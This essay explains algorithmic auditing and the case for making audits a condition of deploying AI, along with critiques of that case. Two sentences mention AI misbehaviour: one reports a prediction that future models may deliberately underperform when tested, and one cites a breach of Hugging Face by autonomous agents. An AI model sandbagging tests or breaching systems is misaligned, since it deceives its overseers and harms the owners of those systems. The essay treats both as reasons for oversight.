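# Algorithmic auditing: the case for making audits a condition of deploying AI systems

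## What an algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion that others can rely on. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a feed that picks the next video, or a general-purpose language model. The organisation whose system or practices are examined is called the auditee. New York City and the European Union have made audits compulsory for certain systems, yet those who write about or conduct audits still disagree about what counts as one. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. Part of the reason for the confusion is that the word entered computing from two sources.

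### Two origins

In the 1950s, American community groups began sending pairs of testers, matched in everything but race, to ask the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace the word "audit" to these visits and describe how the US housing department adopted the method in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Social scientists still use "audit study" to mean this kind of field experiment, which Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, recommends where people would not answer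 a survey candidly. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using the method on online platforms. They recognized that a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine would be about that particular search engine.

The other tradition behind algorithmic auditing is accounting. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited accounts. In this tradition, the auditor checks managers' reports on behalf of owners who cannot check for themselves. Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* (1997) is the standard critique, called the practice a "ritual of verification" and argued that it mainly produces comfort. The housing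 testers had a different aim, and Mökander finds the same tension between motives in AI auditing.

### The five elements

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit broadly enough to cover both traditions, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have carried out audits under New York City's law on hiring software, propose a narrower definition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their "criterion audit" is an external evaluation that determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Together, the two definitions give an audit five elements: a criterion, an auditor, evidence, a conclusion and a consequence. The example of a tool that ranks job applicants illustrates what each element does.

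The criterion is the law, standard, policy or claim against which the auditor judges the evidence. Lam and colleagues ask for conditions that an auditor can observe and that leave no doubt whether the tool meets them. "The tool should be fair" is too vague, since two honest auditors could look at the same figures and disagree. A more precise criterion could use the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the tool puts forward 300 of the men and 160 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the tool does not meet that criterion. A different criterion may require different evidence.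 If the vendor advertises that its scores predict who will do well in the job, an auditor checking that claim needs records of how the people hired have performed, not selection rates.

The auditor has to be independent of the people who built the tool, but researchers disagree about how independent. Birhane and colleagues accept an employee of the vendor who works separately from the engineers. Lam and colleagues accept only someone who has no contract with the auditee, or whose fee comes with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 papers on audits that extend beyond the model to the larger system around it, and found that more than half did not specify who the auditor was.

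Evidence may come from the auditor's own tests or from the auditee's. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, the auditor runs applications through the ranking tool and calculates the results. In indirect verification, the vendor does this testing and hands over its results, policies and procedures, and the auditor checks whether the work was sound. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification because it saves effort where the vendor already has an internal audit team, and because an auditor who ran the tests herself cannot easily vouch for their rigour. But it changes what a pass means. If the criterion concerns only the quality of the testing, a vendor that tested its tool impeccably and found an impact ratio of 0.67 passes. In both approaches, the evidence also depends on whether the auditor can examine only the tool's outputs or its inner workings as well.

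The conclusion states whether the auditee met the criterion, and readers need to know what it covers. In the 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which Davis and colleagues discuss, the auditors examined only one product and stated explicitly what they had left out. A conclusion can also go out of date, since a ranking tool retrained on new hiring data is no longer quite the tool that passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, would give each finding a validity period and have auditors revisit it when the system changes. Outsiders must also be able to read the conclusion. Lam and colleagues make at least partial publication a condition of their criterion audit, though they report that most auditing work stays private, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

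The last element of an audit is a consequence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, holds that an audit continues after the performance analysis, because the auditee must face consequences or otherwise act on the result. The vendor of the ranking tool might have to remove the feature that produces the gap, or the employer might have to stop using the tool. Not every definition includes this element. Lam and colleagues, for instance, rely on disclosure to enable regulators and the public to act. But there is good reason to require consequences. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of these audits led to the intended accountability.

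A defect in any of the five can lead to audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports. Hiring software is the usual example. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites research on New York City's law which suggests that an audit can meet the legal requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

### Evaluations, impact assessments, conformity assessments and certificates

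Some authors also count several similar procedures as audits. One is evaluation, which tests what a system does or can do. The comparison of selection rates above is an evaluation, and it becomes audit evidence only when an auditor judges it against a criterion and reports the outcome. Many papers stop before that point. Davis and colleagues concluded that the audits in their review resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Most have no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the papers refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly two-thirds of the papers propose a method instead of applying one, so the figures are better evidence about a young literature than about how working auditors operate.

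An impact assessment is a documented forecast of a system's harms and of the measures against them, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses the system. For example, the vendor of a ranking tool might foresee that gaps in employment will count against parents, and plan to leave them out of the score. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments by their output. An audit has to reach a determination such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment produces something open-ended, typically a ranked list of risks. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, add that an impact assessment can cover more than an audit does, including the trade-offs that went into releasing the system at all. The two categories can overlap. In 2018, Facebook engaged the non-profit organisation Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar,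 and Raji and colleagues cite the resulting impact assessment as an example of a third-party audit.

Conformity assessment is the EU's legal term for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, either the provider or an outside body carries it out. The EU's AI Act does not describe the procedure as an audit, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists it as one of five types of audit, and Lam and colleagues cite an argument to the same effect. Of the five elements, it clearly has a criterion, which is the legal requirements, and a consequence, which is access to the market. It may lack an auditor, because a provider that assesses its own product need not involve anyone at a distance from the people who made it.

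A certificate records that something has met a standard. It can result from an audit, much as the organic label on American food depends on an inspection against a federal standard. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, envisage certificates for engineers as well as systems. An employer who buys a certified ranking tool knows that it passed, but needs the audit report to find out what it passed and how long ago.

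### Assurance

"Assurance" is the most confusing of these terms, because authors who agree on most other things use it in incompatible ways. Koshiyama and colleagues, who set out a framework for auditing a single system, treat assurance as the outcome of an audit. After the auditor assesses the algorithm and somebody mitigates its faults, assurance is the declaration that the result conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. Certification is one form of assurance.

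Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reverse this and treat the audit as one major part of assurance. They borrow the distinction from business accounting, where, they say, an audit checks the accuracy of a company's records and assurance examines the processes that produced them. They describe three differences for AI. An audit looks at a system's outcomes, and assurance also looks at how people built it. Audits mostly happen after deployment, whereas assurance continues throughout a system's life. Audits are punitive, in that they establish how a system fails to comply, while assurance is more often constructive and involves working with the people responsible to reduce the risks. An auditor in this sense would compare selection rates from the finished ranking tool. Someone providing assurance might start during design, interview managers,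 developers and recruiters, ask where the training data came from, and finish with recommendations.

The distinction between audit and assurance is useful, but most people do not make it when they speak. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. Mökander, for example, divides audits into technology-oriented ones, which test the system, and process-oriented ones, which examine the provider's governance and quality control. Kim and colleagues would call only the first kind an audit. The history of auditing does not favour a strict division either. According to Mökander, financial auditors have examined processes and advised managers since the 1980s, and safety audits mainly examine an organisation's safety culture. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" to stress improvement that an organisation may seek voluntarily.

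Their third contrast does matter in practice, whatever its two sides are called. A consultant who has spent six months helping a vendor repair its ranking tool is badly placed to fail that tool in an audit. Lam and colleagues therefore list a ban on selling other services to the auditee as a possible safeguard of an auditor's independence.

In both usages, the purpose of an examination is to give justified confidence to people who cannot check for themselves. This is the most useful meaning of "assurance", and "justified" is the most important word in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows from accounting the term "expectations gap", the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor actually agreed to check. A job applicant who hears that an employer's software has "passed an audit" may well assume that it assessed her fairly, when the auditor may only have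 compared selection rates for men and women.

### Internal, contracted and outsider audits

Auditors also differ in their relation to the auditee, but the usual labels for this are misleading because different papers use them differently. Suppose a vendor pays a consulting firm to audit its ranking tool. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would call this a second-party audit, because it reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues follow the convention in other industries and use "third-party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to conduct the audit, which could well describe the firm. Birhane and colleagues would call the firm an internal auditor, because it has a contract with its target. It is clearer to call an audit "internal" when the auditee's own staff conduct it, "contracted" when the auditee engages a firm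 to conduct it, and "outsider" when the auditor has no contract with the auditee.

Internal auditors have the most access, but they answer to the company whose product they are judging. Contracted auditors are somewhat more independent, though the client may still control what the public learns. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product and controlled publication of the audit, and conflicting reports of the findings followed.

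Outsiders choose their own targets and can publish what they like, but they have less access to the systems they investigate, and companies may retaliate against them. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, but say that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. Lam and colleagues exclude it from their framework because the investigator lacks adequate access to the system. Birhane and colleagues include it, which is the better choice for a general definition because an outsider can supply a criterion, evidence and a published conclusion, and several outsider investigations have led companies to withdraw or redesign their products.

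An outsider could still audit the ranking tool much as the housing testers did their work, by sending in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on deception and wastes innocent people's time, and that only a question of real public importance can justify it. If the tool scored the two applications differently, the outsider would have good evidence of discrimination. She probably couldn't find out why the scores differed, because the vendor owns the training data and the model.

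## The argument for requiring audits before deployment

A job applicant whom a ranking tool rejects cannot tell whether it treated her fairly, and the employer who bought the tool may know little more. The argument for requiring audits before deployment starts from this ignorance. In full, it goes like this:

1. People outside a company cannot see whether its AI system is safe or lawful.
2. The company gains by overstating how safe or lawful the system is.
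3. Publishing everything about the system is not possible, and would not be enough if it were.
4. Lawsuits come after the harm, and courts struggle with causes that nobody can see.
5. An independent expert should therefore examine the system, and whether the company may deploy it should depend on the result.

Most authors defend only part of this argument. Koshiyama and colleagues rely on the similarity to financial audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* relies on confidential evidence and the weakness of companies "checking their own homework". Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019), in *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, derive the case for auditing from European data protection law. Farley and Lansang (2025) give the fullest defence in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They want the US government to mandate audits by professional auditors and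 to supervise the auditors.

### What outsiders cannot know

Farley and Lansang imagine a regional insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" and sets its premiums with AI. Customers in some parts of town complain about their bills. An auditor submits test applications and confirms that customers in those areas pay more. She then uses her access to the insurer's systems to trace the higher premiums to the model's reliance on old accident data, from a time when many young drivers lived there.

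The customers could perhaps have run the test applications themselves, but they could not have found the cause. Outsiders would find it even harder to show that a system has no faults, because even a thousand matched pairs of applications with equal scores prove nothing about untested cases. An audit before deployment has to support the claim that a system is sound, so it needs access that an exposé does not need.

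Outsiders may be unable to test some of the most capable models at all, because a company can use a model internally without selling it. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of these models had no more access than an ordinary user. It predicts that confidential information will matter more over time, partly because future systems may deliberately underperform when tested.

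The company has the information, but it has reasons to present it favourably. A developer decides whether its own model is too risky to release while competing with other developers to release first, and managers can press the safety team to narrow its review or sign off early. The market may make this worse, because a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer has higher costs and no advantage in sales. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits would let customers see the difference and reward it.

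Its cautionary example is Boeing. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

Companies may also prefer not to know whether their systems have problems. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, founder of the auditing firm ORCAA, as saying that the most common reason she fails to win a client is that lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix, and the company will then lose "plausible deniability".

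Internal checks do sometimes work. In 2015 an internal review at Amazon stopped the company from deploying a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. But Farley and Lansang point out that Amazon gave no sign of which standard it had applied, and that smaller companies cannot afford separate audit teams. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company's review was honest. By September 2026 this had become a practical problem for the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported wide agreement that the industry needs oversight, but little trust in the companies or in the safety advocates who come from inside them. Distrust of those advocates matters here because many of the people with the skills to audit a frontier developer have worked for one.

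### Why publication and lawsuits fall short

Requiring companies to publish what they know would expose some information that *Frontier AI Auditing* argues should stay secret. Companies already withhold details of how they think people might use their models to make biological or chemical weapons, since those details could help people do so. Farley and Lansang give the example of software that watches students during online exams. If a vendor published what it counts as suspicious behaviour, it would show students how to cheat.

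Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information. Farley and Lansang follow the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that the state grants trade secret protection and may limit it. In 1919 the US Supreme Court found no constitutional right to sell goods without giving the buyer fair information about them, and in 1937 it upheld a law that made fertilizer producers print a chemical analysis on every package. A legislature could probably force AI companies to disclose a good deal. The premise that full publication is impossible is therefore too strong, but one can defend the claim that publishing some information would be dangerous.

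The better objection is that most readers could do little with what a company published. Code means little without the inputs it runs on, and a neural network's parameters do not explain its decisions the way the coefficients of a simple regression can. Farley and Lansang borrow an illustration from two computer scientists, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan. A bouncer who discriminates can announce the same innocent rules every night. An investigator learns more by testing him than by reading those rules. If the bouncer has to explain each refusal, the investigator can send him two people who are identical under the rules and catch him in a contradiction.

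Europe has tried a different kind of disclosure, to the individual. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and scholars have debated whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *The Next Chapter in the GDPR’s “Right to Explanation” Debate*, a working paper that preceded the joint article, Casey (2018) concluded that the right exists but may not extend to a complete explanation of each decision. He thought the debate had overlooked a larger change, the strong powers the law gave national data protection authorities to investigate and punish. In his view, the right gets its force from those powers, together with auditing and the duty to build data protection into a system from the start.

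Audits are preferable to explanations for some purposes. An explanation may help an applicant contest her own rejection, but she cannot calculate an impact ratio from it, because that requires the results for all applicants.

Lawsuits can also hold companies to account, but their main defect is that they come after the harm. The United States began to require approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937, and no court could have compensated them adequately. A second objection, that courts cannot cope with opaque systems, is weaker. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that algorithms often operate as black boxes, but argues that judges should demand explanations and could, case by case, shape the kinds that developers learn to provide. American courts have already looked into the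 workings of a risk score used in a criminal sentencing and a system for rating teachers. If Deeks is right, judges can do something about opacity, but only after someone has suffered harm, suspected the algorithm and found the money to sue.

Audits and lawsuits also support each other. Nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a company that deploys a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an audit could document what the company had checked beforehand, which might help a careful company as much as a claimant. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) attributes recent calls for independent oversight partly to a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots. It also cites the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by autonomous OpenAI agents.

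If neither remedy is enough, someone independent has to examine the confidential evidence and report on it. Governments could do this themselves, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. Farley and Lansang favour a similar division of labour. Both proposals assume that a private auditor can remain independent of the companies it examines.

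### Useful, mandatory or blocking

People who accept this reasoning often shift, without saying so, between three increasingly strong conclusions: that audits are useful, that the law should require them, and that a failed audit should prevent deployment.

An audit is useful only if it finds faults that the developer missed or concealed and somebody acts on the findings. With the developers' agreement, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several frontier models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But in August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising without its agreement. Birhane and colleagues found that audits often fail to bring about the accountability they aim for, and critics such as the legal scholar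 Margot Kaminski have asked what audits leave out. This evidence suggests that audits are most likely to be useful when the developer wants the findings or has to take them into account.

The argument for a legal requirement also assumes that the companies most in need of an audit will not volunteer for one, which is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects customers, investors and insurers to demand audits, but notes that a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which gives little priority to selling its systems, would feel little of this pressure. Companies that volunteer also bear costs that their rivals avoid. Even so, the paper does not recommend a general mandate. It proposes that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and says that a wider mandate might burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

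They also point to a more basic difficulty: existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply. The law often requires only that a company have some safety policy. If an auditor can only check whether the company follows that policy, the audit reveals little when the policy requires almost nothing.

Farley and Lansang would deal with this in stages. The first mandates would cover the most sensitive uses of AI and those where existing law is weakest. An oversight agency would certify auditors, review their work and develop standards, and mandates would expand as the standards settled. They predict a "virtuous cycle", in which the public learns what a successful audit means and begins to demand more audits. They also argue that the agency need not wait for perfect methods. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on emissions that no manufacturer could yet meet, and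 in *Nuvio v. FCC* a federal court upheld an order that gave internet telephone companies 120 days to connect emergency calls to local services. Both precedents show that a regulator can push companies to improve their technology. The precedents are less useful where people disagree about the goal, since everyone in *Nuvio* knew what a successful emergency call was.

Some authors predict mandatory audits without quite arguing for them. Koshiyama and colleagues expect the law to require audits increasingly often. Casey predicted that auditing would become the "gold standard" for companies that use machine learning, inside and outside the EU. His reasoning suggests that a government can prompt many audits without explicitly requiring them, if it imposes a general duty and a penalty large enough to make companies check whether they comply.

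Farley and Lansang do not adopt the much stronger idea that a failed audit should block deployment. They present auditing as an alternative to a ban, because legislators with imperfect information may ban good uses of AI along with bad ones. A company whose system failed an audit would get time to repair it, and the law could suspend liability for the system's operation in the meantime to encourage companies to be open with their auditors. But an applicant rejected by a faulty tool during that period could be left without a remedy, even though the argument for audits set out to protect people like her.

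Others do want deployment to depend on the audit's result. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that audits "produce reports, not licenses", and proposes a machine-readable authorisation that would state whether a system may operate for a given purpose in a given jurisdiction, much as an airworthiness certificate does for an aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how such approval might work for frontier AI, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. It also cites a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licences that would depend on conditions including testing before deployment, and for a regulator that could audit applicants.

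*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The proposal followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, as a template. To stop a release as well as test the model, the body would need its members or a legislature to give it that power.

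The case for blocking deployment also depends on how accurate the audit is. Suppose 10 of 100 hiring tools break the law, and an audit catches 8 of them but also wrongly fails 9 of the 90 lawful tools. More than half of the 17 tools that fail are then lawful. If failed tools can be repaired and reviewed again, the vendors of the nine lawful tools lose some time. If failed tools are barred from the market, those vendors lose their sales and employers lose nine good products, while two unlawful tools still go on sale. Whether blocking is worth these losses depends on how much damage the eight unlawful tools it stopped would have done and whether anyone could have undone it. For a hiring tool, a period for repairs may well be the better rule. A much higher rate of mistaken failures would be tolerable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because no later correction would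 help.

### The likeness to financial audit

Much of the confidence behind these proposals comes from accounting. *Auditing large language models* (2023) argues that auditors can check an AI system for robustness, legality and adherence to ethical principles just as they check financial transactions for correctness, completeness and legality. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares a system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's properties and risks, to a company's financial statements. It compares the developer's safety and security measures to internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts reliable.

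Financial audits show that companies can let outsiders see their most sensitive records every year, under strict terms, and stay in business. But published accounts reveal little about how a company makes its products, and a useful report on an AI model might reveal a lot. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described how Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to one of its sources, what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Auditing therefore still leaves a conflict over secrecy, but only over what goes into the report.

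The comparison is weaker on standards. An accountant applies rules that regulators and the profession have already settled. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls even the notion of an AI audit "ill-defined and inexact". Supporters of audits also use the same words for different criteria. Farley and Lansang call a system unfair if it misleads people or exposes them to fraud, and treat discrimination separately as a violation of rights. By that definition, a ranking tool with an impact ratio of 0.67 could be fair as long as its vendor was honest about it. Criteria can also conflict. Koshiyama and colleagues note that reducing bias may lower accuracy, and that making a model easier to explain may weaken its privacy. Somebody has to decide which matters more, and an auditor has no special authority to do so.

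Financial accounts also describe a past period, and examining the records does not change them. An audit before deployment concerns future behaviour, among users who may do things no tester thought of. The system also keeps changing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Financial auditors work with easier material and have still failed badly, as the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed.

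These differences can widen the expectations gap. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) points out that auditors who cannot examine an AI service directly may vouch only for the provider's internal controls. Making deployment conditional on passing an audit could widen the gap further, because people tend to assume that what the law permits is safe.

Defenders can answer the objection about standards by saying that an audit needs only a stated criterion, not universal agreement about ethics. In a summary of their framework for the OECD, Koshiyama and colleagues say that assurance covers only the law or standard the auditor applied, not every relevant law. New York City's law on hiring software, for instance, confines the audit to bias. Farley and Lansang add that financial regulators already work with flexible standards. The American body that inspects auditors looks for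 "deficiencies", such as a failure to gather sufficient evidence, and what counts as sufficient can change with the technology.

Because AI systems change after they are audited, proponents of required audits say the findings should expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how auditors would renew them, with periodic examinations of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Farley and Lansang would also have auditors examine how a company updates its model, not just the latest version.

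The reply on standards is convincing for hiring, where the law already specifies something to measure, but less so for frontier models, where the criteria are still being developed. The reply on change is also convincing, but it implies that one audit before deployment is not enough. If a finding may hold for only weeks, that audit can justify at most the first weeks of deployment, and permission to continue would have to depend on every later audit. Frontier developers were far from such a system in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside assessments as one-off snapshots.

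Aircraft and medicines are better precedents than financial accounts for a rule that blocks deployment, because a regulator approves them before use and keeps monitoring them afterwards. But the regulator also knows what each product is for. A tool that ranks job applicants has a similarly clear purpose, so a legislature that wanted to make deployment depend on an audit could sensibly begin with tools of that kind. A general-purpose model has no single use for which a regulator could approve it.

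## Kaminski and other critics on what audits leave out

Suppose a legislature began with hiring tools and required each one to pass an audit before any employer could use it, and suppose the auditors were competent and the criterion was clear. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has asked in a series of articles what such a system would still leave out. She counts herself among the scholars who called for the regulatory tools, such as audits, that she now criticises. She thinks these tools are useful but incomplete, and that legislators who rely on them alone make several important choices without noticing.

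### Individual rights and public accountability

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) sorts the reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions into three kinds. Instrumental concerns are about bad results, such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about respect for the people the system judges and for their autonomy. Justificatory concerns are about whether the system's reasoning is legitimate.

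An audit that compares selection rates addresses only instrumental concerns. In a later article, *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski mentions hiring software whose scores changed when a candidate wore glasses or had a bookshelf in the background. Such a tool could recommend men and women at identical rates, for an impact ratio of 1, while ranking candidates for reasons no employer would want to defend.

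Kaminski concluded in 2019 that no single approach can meet all three concerns, and proposed a combination. Individuals would have due process rights, and regulators would oversee whole systems through "collaborative governance", in which public authorities and companies share the work of regulation. Audits fit best into this shared oversight. She argues that it will fail unless the public and the people affected can also hold the participants to account. One danger is that a law may require companies to be fair but let them decide what fairness means. A company can then choose a definition that suits it, and an auditor who applies that definition will pass the system.

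Oversight of the whole system can also support individual rights. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) say they think the debate over a right to explanation has been too narrow. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for some uses of personal data, and they want companies to use it to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems. A rejected applicant might then learn how a ranking tool treats applicants in general, as well as why it ranked her where it did. The general information would supply some of what an individual explanation omits, but only if companies released it, and Kaminski notes that the GDPR does not require them to publish their assessments.

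### The baggage of risk regulation

By 2023 Kaminski was also asking what using audits and similar tools entails. She places audits within risk regulation, the body of law that tries to prevent or reduce harm from complex technologies, usually in advance and across a whole population. Its tools include precautionary measures such as bans and licences, risk analysis and mitigation, and measures such as recalls once a product is in use. Audits, testing and impact assessments are forms of risk analysis and mitigation.

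Kaminski compared five laws, bills and frameworks: the GDPR, the draft EU AI Act, a proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Washington State bill, and voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They relied heavily on analysis and mitigation, much of it by the companies themselves, and none set up a true licensing system. She finds the arguments for risk regulation "often quite convincing", because AI can harm many people at once in ways that are hard to trace in court. But legislators who borrow it from environmental and safety law also import what she calls its "policy baggage", the problems it already had in those fields.

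The first piece of baggage is the assumption that people will use the technology. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word "techno-correctionist" for trying to fix a system without asking whether anyone should use it. One of her examples is NarxCare, software that searches state prescription records for signs of opioid misuse and, in at least eight states, gives each patient an Overdose Risk Score. Doctors officially make the final decision, but most states require them to consult such databases and tools or risk losing their licences. According to one study she cites, the patients the software flags for "doctor shopping" are often cancer patients who have to see several specialists.

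An auditor could measure how often that happens, and the vendor could then reduce it, without either having to ask whether scoring patients does any good. Kaminski cites another scholar's conclusion that there is no scientific indication that prescription monitoring reduces overdose deaths. An audit could test the claim that the score saves lives, so the fault lies more in the choice of criterion than in auditing itself. But a vendor has little reason to commission that audit, so the law would have to require it.

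Risk regulation also gives more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as identity theft, than to losses of dignity or autonomy. Kaminski gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Averages cause a related problem by hiding people who differ from the majority. Federal guidance on hiring software warns about game-like tests that blind applicants cannot perform, and an auditor who compared only the selection rates of men and women would miss this problem.

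Numbers can make a policy choice look like a technical finding, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". When American regulators had to decide how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies to humans. Kaminski describes this as a policy decision in numerical form. The 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule is also a policy decision. An auditor who passes a ranking tool with an impact ratio of 0.81 is applying a decision about how much inequality to tolerate, and the people who made that decision should have to defend it in public.

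Risk regulation usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect, and it sometimes takes away their other remedies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device barred injured patients from bringing claims under state law. Farley and Lansang's proposal to suspend liability during repairs carries the same danger. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information, because court cases can show them where their standards are too weak.

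Kaminski acknowledges that none of the five texts she compared gives companies immunity from lawsuits, but she argues that lawsuits over AI will often fail anyway, because victims struggle to prove what caused their harm or to persuade a court that it counts as a legal injury. An audit requirement does not have to make this worse, but it gives an injured person nothing unless the legislature also creates a remedy.

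### Four purposes for an audit

People who agree that the law should regulate risk may still disagree about what that regulation should do. Kaminski describes four models of risk regulation and uses them mainly to explain disagreements about impact assessments. The models are just as useful for audits, because the auditor of a ranking tool would have a different job under each one.

In the quantitative model, which emerged in American administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s, regulators measure a harm and typically weigh the costs and benefits of reducing it. The auditor supplies the measurements. She might estimate how many qualified applicants the tool wrongly rejects, so that the regulator can judge whether the benefits of a stricter limit justify its costs.

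The model of democratic oversight comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires a public statement of a project's environmental effects before work begins. An audit under this model is meant to inform public debate about whether employers should use the tool. The report would have to appear before deployment, in language job applicants could follow. Critics of the environmental statements complain that they disclose effects but don't forbid anything, and an audit modelled on them would have the same weakness.

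In a third model, regulators rate firms or activities by risk and concentrate their inspections where the rating is highest. Kaminski traces this model to the Hampton Report, a 2005 British review of inspection and enforcement. An audit would help regulators decide where to inspect, and a poor result might lead them to inspect the vendor.

In enterprise risk management, the model behind NIST's guidance, a company organises itself to find and reduce its own risks. Its managers use audits to learn what to repair. They would want audits throughout an AI tool's life, and would probably want to keep the results private.

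One audit cannot easily serve all these purposes. Managers may be less candid with an auditor if they expect the findings to be published, and applicants have no reason to trust a report they cannot see. The conflict that Reuters described, over what outside evaluators of Anthropic and OpenAI may publish, is partly a conflict between enterprise risk management and democratic oversight. As a compromise, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have had the Federal Trade Commission publish an annual report and a database containing parts of companies' impact assessments, while letting companies keep the full documents private. Kaminski calls this approach creative, but she expects that outsiders will never see much of what companies do under AI risk regulation, and she doubts that companies will truly reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside scrutiny.

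Kaminski wants legislators to keep risk regulation but use more of its tools, including conditional licences and thresholds at which a company must shut a system down. She also wants them to consider liability and individual rights. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short statement of her argument, she writes that regulators must "do better than light-touch risk regulation" if they want to address the harms of AI.

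### Do audits displace firmer limits?

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues are more hostile. In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), they include audits among the "half measures" that legislators adopt when they should be drawing firm limits. They worry that audits and similar procedures create an illusion of protection and let legislators believe they have done enough. They point partly to the history of privacy law, where they argue that companies turned procedural checks into box-ticking and kept business models that depend on surveillance.

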